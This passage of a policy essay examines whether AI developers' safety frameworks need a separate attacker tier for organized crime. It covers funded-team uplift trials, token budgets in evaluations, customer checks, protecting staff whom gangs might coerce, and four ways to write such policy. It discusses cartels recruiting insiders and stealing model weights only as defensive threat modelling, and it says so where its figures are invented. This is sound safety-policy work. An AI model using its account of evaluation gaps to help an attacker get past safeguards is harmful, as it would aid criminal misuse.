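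The teams should do their own hiring, because a real group could fail by hiring the wrong people. They should also choose from a small pool of candidates, since the Sinaloa Cartel's recruiter struggled to find suitable chemistry students. A team that could choose from every graduate in Boston would have an unrealistic advantage. Each month the team leader would decide whether to continue, change course or fire someone, without expert advice on whether the work was going well. An outside laboratory or security firm would check the final result.

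Several of Zhang's suggestions fit this design. When the attacker is an organization, he recommends several sessions with a division of labor. He also recommends giving participants enough time to get used to the equipment before judging them, and he wants testers to justify the equipment they provide. Equipment can affect the result a good deal. In an early trial at Los Alamos for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

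The team trial could turn out very differently from a trial with novices or experts. The figures below are invented.

| Participants | Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices working alone | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Experts | 60% | 66% | 6 |
| Funded team whose graduates need the model | 10% | 35% | 25 |
| Funded team whose graduates are good enough already | 50% | 54% | 4 |
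| Funded team that can't tell good work from bad | 3% | 5% | 2 |

If the first kind of funded team is realistic, a developer that tested only novices and experts would miss most of the danger. If either of the other two is realistic, the developer would learn little from the team trial and could skip it next time.

The Los Alamos pilot is weak evidence that hired help can partly replace a model. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine genetic engineering task, half of them with ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, as did one of the five without it. Those who failed then got brief guidance from an expert and a second attempt, which raised the totals to four with ChatGPT and three without. With so few people, these results could easily be due to chance. But a crime group can pay for both guidance and second attempts, so a trial that allows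 neither may exaggerate how much a model would help it.

Cost is the main objection to a team trial. Detecting a rise from 10% to 35% with the usual 80% reliability would take about 43 teams with the model and 43 without. That would cost about $86 million, and the model would be out of date by the end. Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They would divide the task into segments, have each participant attempt every segment even after failing an earlier one, and record in detail where people get stuck. Studying a dozen teams that way would cost $12 million and might show whether the graduates, the model or the boss was the weak point.

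Testing groups has some precedent. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a model. The model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. The trial used models from the summer of 2023 and stopped at planning, so it is weak evidence about a group that can buy equipment and try things out.

### How much computing should a test allow?

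Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write on each task. If a rich attacker would pay for more tokens, the test may understate what that attacker could do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that the token limit matters a great deal in hacking. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the length of the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length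 from about 2 hours to about 14.

The benefit of higher token limits is not a strong argument for treating rich attackers separately, because amateurs can afford them too. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An amateur with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. The low limits therefore understate what almost any attacker could do, and developers should raise them for every tier.

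Money starts to matter again for very long projects. AISI expects work that takes a person weeks to require billions of tokens. At the Claude price, 5 billion tokens would cost $4,250, so a hundred attempts would cost $425,000. A cartel could afford that, unlike most amateurs, though falling prices may soon close this gap too.

More tokens don't always improve a model's results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that usually ran out of tokens on the hacking tasks it failed, though apparently that wasn't why it failed. Its results were barely better with a limit of 5 million tokens than with 2.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending raised success on attack exercises, but the most expensive runs didn't necessarily do best on a test of defensive investigation.

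*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind AISI's follow-up, has the most useful result for assessing crime groups. The researchers let models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the extra submissions added about 25 percentage points with this feedback and only about 9 without it. On three of the other four benchmarks, feedback made no clear difference to eventual success. Where feedback does matter, a group with a big budget but nobody who can recognize a right answer gets much less for its money. Such a group might gain more from hiring one person who can check the work than from buying another billion tokens.

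McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a wide range of budgets. The low end indicates what attackers with few resources could do, and the high end indicates what well-resourced ones could do. A developer that follows this advice doesn't need a separate tier to decide how many tokens to allow, but it still has to decide which part of that range should count when it chooses safeguards.

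### Checking customers

Google lists user verification among the measures it may use when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Asking for an identity document probably works better against an amateur than against a cartel. The amateur has to use his own name or find a forgery, while the cartel can pay someone with a clean record to open the account. A developer concerned about cartels would spend less effort checking whether a customer is a real person and more checking whether several customers work on the same project, share devices or get their money from the same source.

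Payments alone are a weak clue, because a subscription of $200 a month is far too small to stand out, whereas money laundering usually involves sums that banks can notice. But investigators may already know the company paying for the subscription. Financial intelligence units, the government agencies that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions, may be able to connect it to a laundering network. The AI developer would need the agency's information to learn about that network, and the agency would need the developer's records to learn what the company is asking the model.

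Unlike most amateurs, a crime group may have someone inside the agency that receives a developer's report. Óscar Sánchez Gil, the Madrid police commander accused of helping cocaine traffickers, ran a division that investigated money laundering. Reporting a suspicious account to the wrong office could warn the group, or expose a journalist who had been asking a chatbot about a local cartel. A sensible arrangement would be for developers to send reports to a small vetted unit and include only the parts of the conversation that the unit needs.

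Honest users in Mexico, Colombia or Ecuador could reasonably object that the burden of all this checking would fall on them. Suppose a country has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 work for crime groups. A check that correctly flags 90% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 criminal accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged accounts would belong to a crime group. If the developer closed them all, it would mostly punish people for living near a cartel, and the cartel could open new accounts through someone in Spain.

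A much larger share of flags would be correct if the developer first narrowed the search by behavior. Suppose 10,000 accounts have repeatedly sought help with dangerous chemistry or break-ins, and 200 of them work for crime groups. The same check would flag 180 of those and 98 others, so about two in three flags would be correct. It would miss the 800 criminal accounts outside the 10,000, many of which might be writing scam messages. That tradeoff is probably acceptable for a safeguard against mass harm. The people wrongly flagged would include chemists and security researchers, who need a quick way to appeal to a human reviewer.

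A tier for crime groups would therefore change how a developer checks accounts, but it shouldn't change which countries it checks.

### Protecting the people with access

Google already plans to vet staff with sensitive access. It judges that, at the capability levels where its misuse safeguards apply, baseline controls such as background checks are enough for now to deal with employees who might misuse its models.

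That judgment may be right for an employee who acts alone. A background check can find debts, a criminal record or an undisclosed second job, all relevant to bribery. But it won't find much on an honest employee whom a gang later threatens, because the gang has no hold over him until it learns something like where his children go to school.

Supporting threatened staff requires different measures. An employee needs someone other than his manager to call at any hour, and a promise that he won't lose his job or pay for reporting an approach. The company could move him off sensitive systems for a while, pay for security at home or help his family relocate. It could also agree with the police beforehand on who will take the case. These are ordinary measures and would cost far less than a new data center.

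The support is meant to make reporting safer than staying silent. In the earlier invented example, threats that cut the reporting rate to 10% gave a group a 50% chance of recruiting an insider. If support brought the rate back up to 25%, that chance would fall to about 29%. For a theft that needs two insiders, the chance of recruiting both would fall from 25% to about 8%.

Governments could help with what companies can't do well. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests sharing intelligence with AI developers and giving them more access to government vetting programs. A warning that traffickers have started asking about a particular data center would be more useful than another annual form about gifts and hospitality.

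A separate tier for crime groups is probably unnecessary for preventing the theft of model weights if developers already defend against hostile states. A company that can stop a leading intelligence agency can probably stop a cartel, and support for threatened staff would also help staff pressured by a foreign government. But few developers have committed to defending every dangerous model against states. Google recommends security below RAND's SL3 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, because it expects the harm to innovation to outweigh the benefit, although it notes that well-resourced states might want these models. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and expect only mandatory standards enforced by the government to offer strong protection against states. That approach would also burden industry the most.

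The argument is much weaker for misuse through ordinary accounts, which security around the weights cannot prevent. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledges that developers' policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced hackers. So the cartel, if it misuses ordinary accounts, often faces no defenses designed to stop states.

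### Four ways to write the policy

A developer could plan for crime groups by creating a separate tier for them, splitting an existing level, describing attackers by their separate resources, or looking only at what the model can do instead of describing attackers.

| Design | What a developer might write |
|---|---|
| A tier of its own | "A group with at least $10 million and two years, but no researchers or hackers on its staff" |
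| A subdivision of OC3 | "OC3-T: groups that can hack. OC3-A: groups that recruit or threaten people with access" |
| An attribute profile | "Money 4–5, time 5, organization 4, domain knowledge 1–2, skill with AI 1–2, infrastructure 1–3" |
| A threshold that names no actor | "The model can break into a well-defended company network without human help" |

The best reason for a separate tier is that once a policy names a type of attacker, someone has to test for it, explain the result and ask for a budget. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern helping people with little skill. A cartel without hackers fits that description, but testers following it would have no particular reason to check what unskilled people could do with $1 million and someone to handle hiring.

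Crime groups vary enormously, which makes them hard to treat as one tier. The family in Michoacán that allegedly cloned officials' voices, a ransomware crew and the Jalisco cartel are all organized crime groups under the UN definition, and no single trial could represent all three. A tier defined by resources would solve most of this problem. It would leave out the family, which is too small, and the ransomware crew, which has hackers. It would also include some attackers that aren't typical criminals, such as a rich extremist movement with no scientists. Including them is fine for testing capability, but less so for estimating how many attacks to expect, because their motives differ. "Organized crime" would therefore be a poor name for the tier, although some crime groups would be good examples of its members.

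Splitting OC3 in two would cause the least disruption because companies and researchers already use RAND's scale. A security team could then say which half of the level a measure is for. Google's level 2+ shows that a company can adjust the scale to suit a particular threat without waiting for RAND to publish a new one.

The new half-level wouldn't fit RAND's cumulative scale, because a cartel that can't hack lacks abilities that even OC1 has. The split would have to label two kinds of operation instead of adding a level. It would also help little outside security, since a cartel with a paid account doesn't need to steal a model.

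**An attribute profile.** Zhang's profiles are the most informative of the four because they let a tester vary one resource at a time and show what a developer has assumed. Zhang compares the current situation to corporate sustainability ratings, where scores from six major agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different things. If two AI companies test against different attackers without saying so, a reader can't tell whether different results come from the models or the assumptions. Zhang proposes that companies publish their profiles in advance and later report how each test used them, which would make it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

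The common complaint that adding tiers gives false precision applies most strongly here. Five attributes with five levels and one with four make 12,500 possible attackers. Nobody can test a model against more than a handful of them, and nobody knows whether the Sinaloa Cartel should score 1 or 2 on its skill with AI. Zhang reasonably addresses this by allowing ranges, such as "Domain knowledge 1–2", which show the uncertainty that a single tier hides. A developer could also start with three or four profiles and merge any two that always lead to the same decision.

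Thresholds can be based on what a model can do, without naming an actor. If a model can carry out an entire attack on its own, it matters much less who is using it. A developer can measure that ability directly, without guessing at users' resources or motives. The Frontier Model Forum finds that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds, which depend on uncertain estimates of future events. Thresholds that name no actor may also still cover crime groups. As of January 2026, one of Meta's cyber thresholds was widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale fraud and scams, the kind that scam compounds run.

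This approach works best for hacking by autonomous models and worst where people still do much of the work. To measure uplift, a developer has to decide whose uplift to measure. If the policy doesn't name an actor, whoever recruits the volunteers makes that choice. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that developers have no agreed meaning for "significant" help, and that it is unclear whether they should worry more about many novices who each gain a little or a single attacker who gains enough for one very large attack. Without a named actor, the tester has to decide that too. A threshold that names no actor is also no use to the people who check accounts or look after threatened employees, since they need to know whom to look for.
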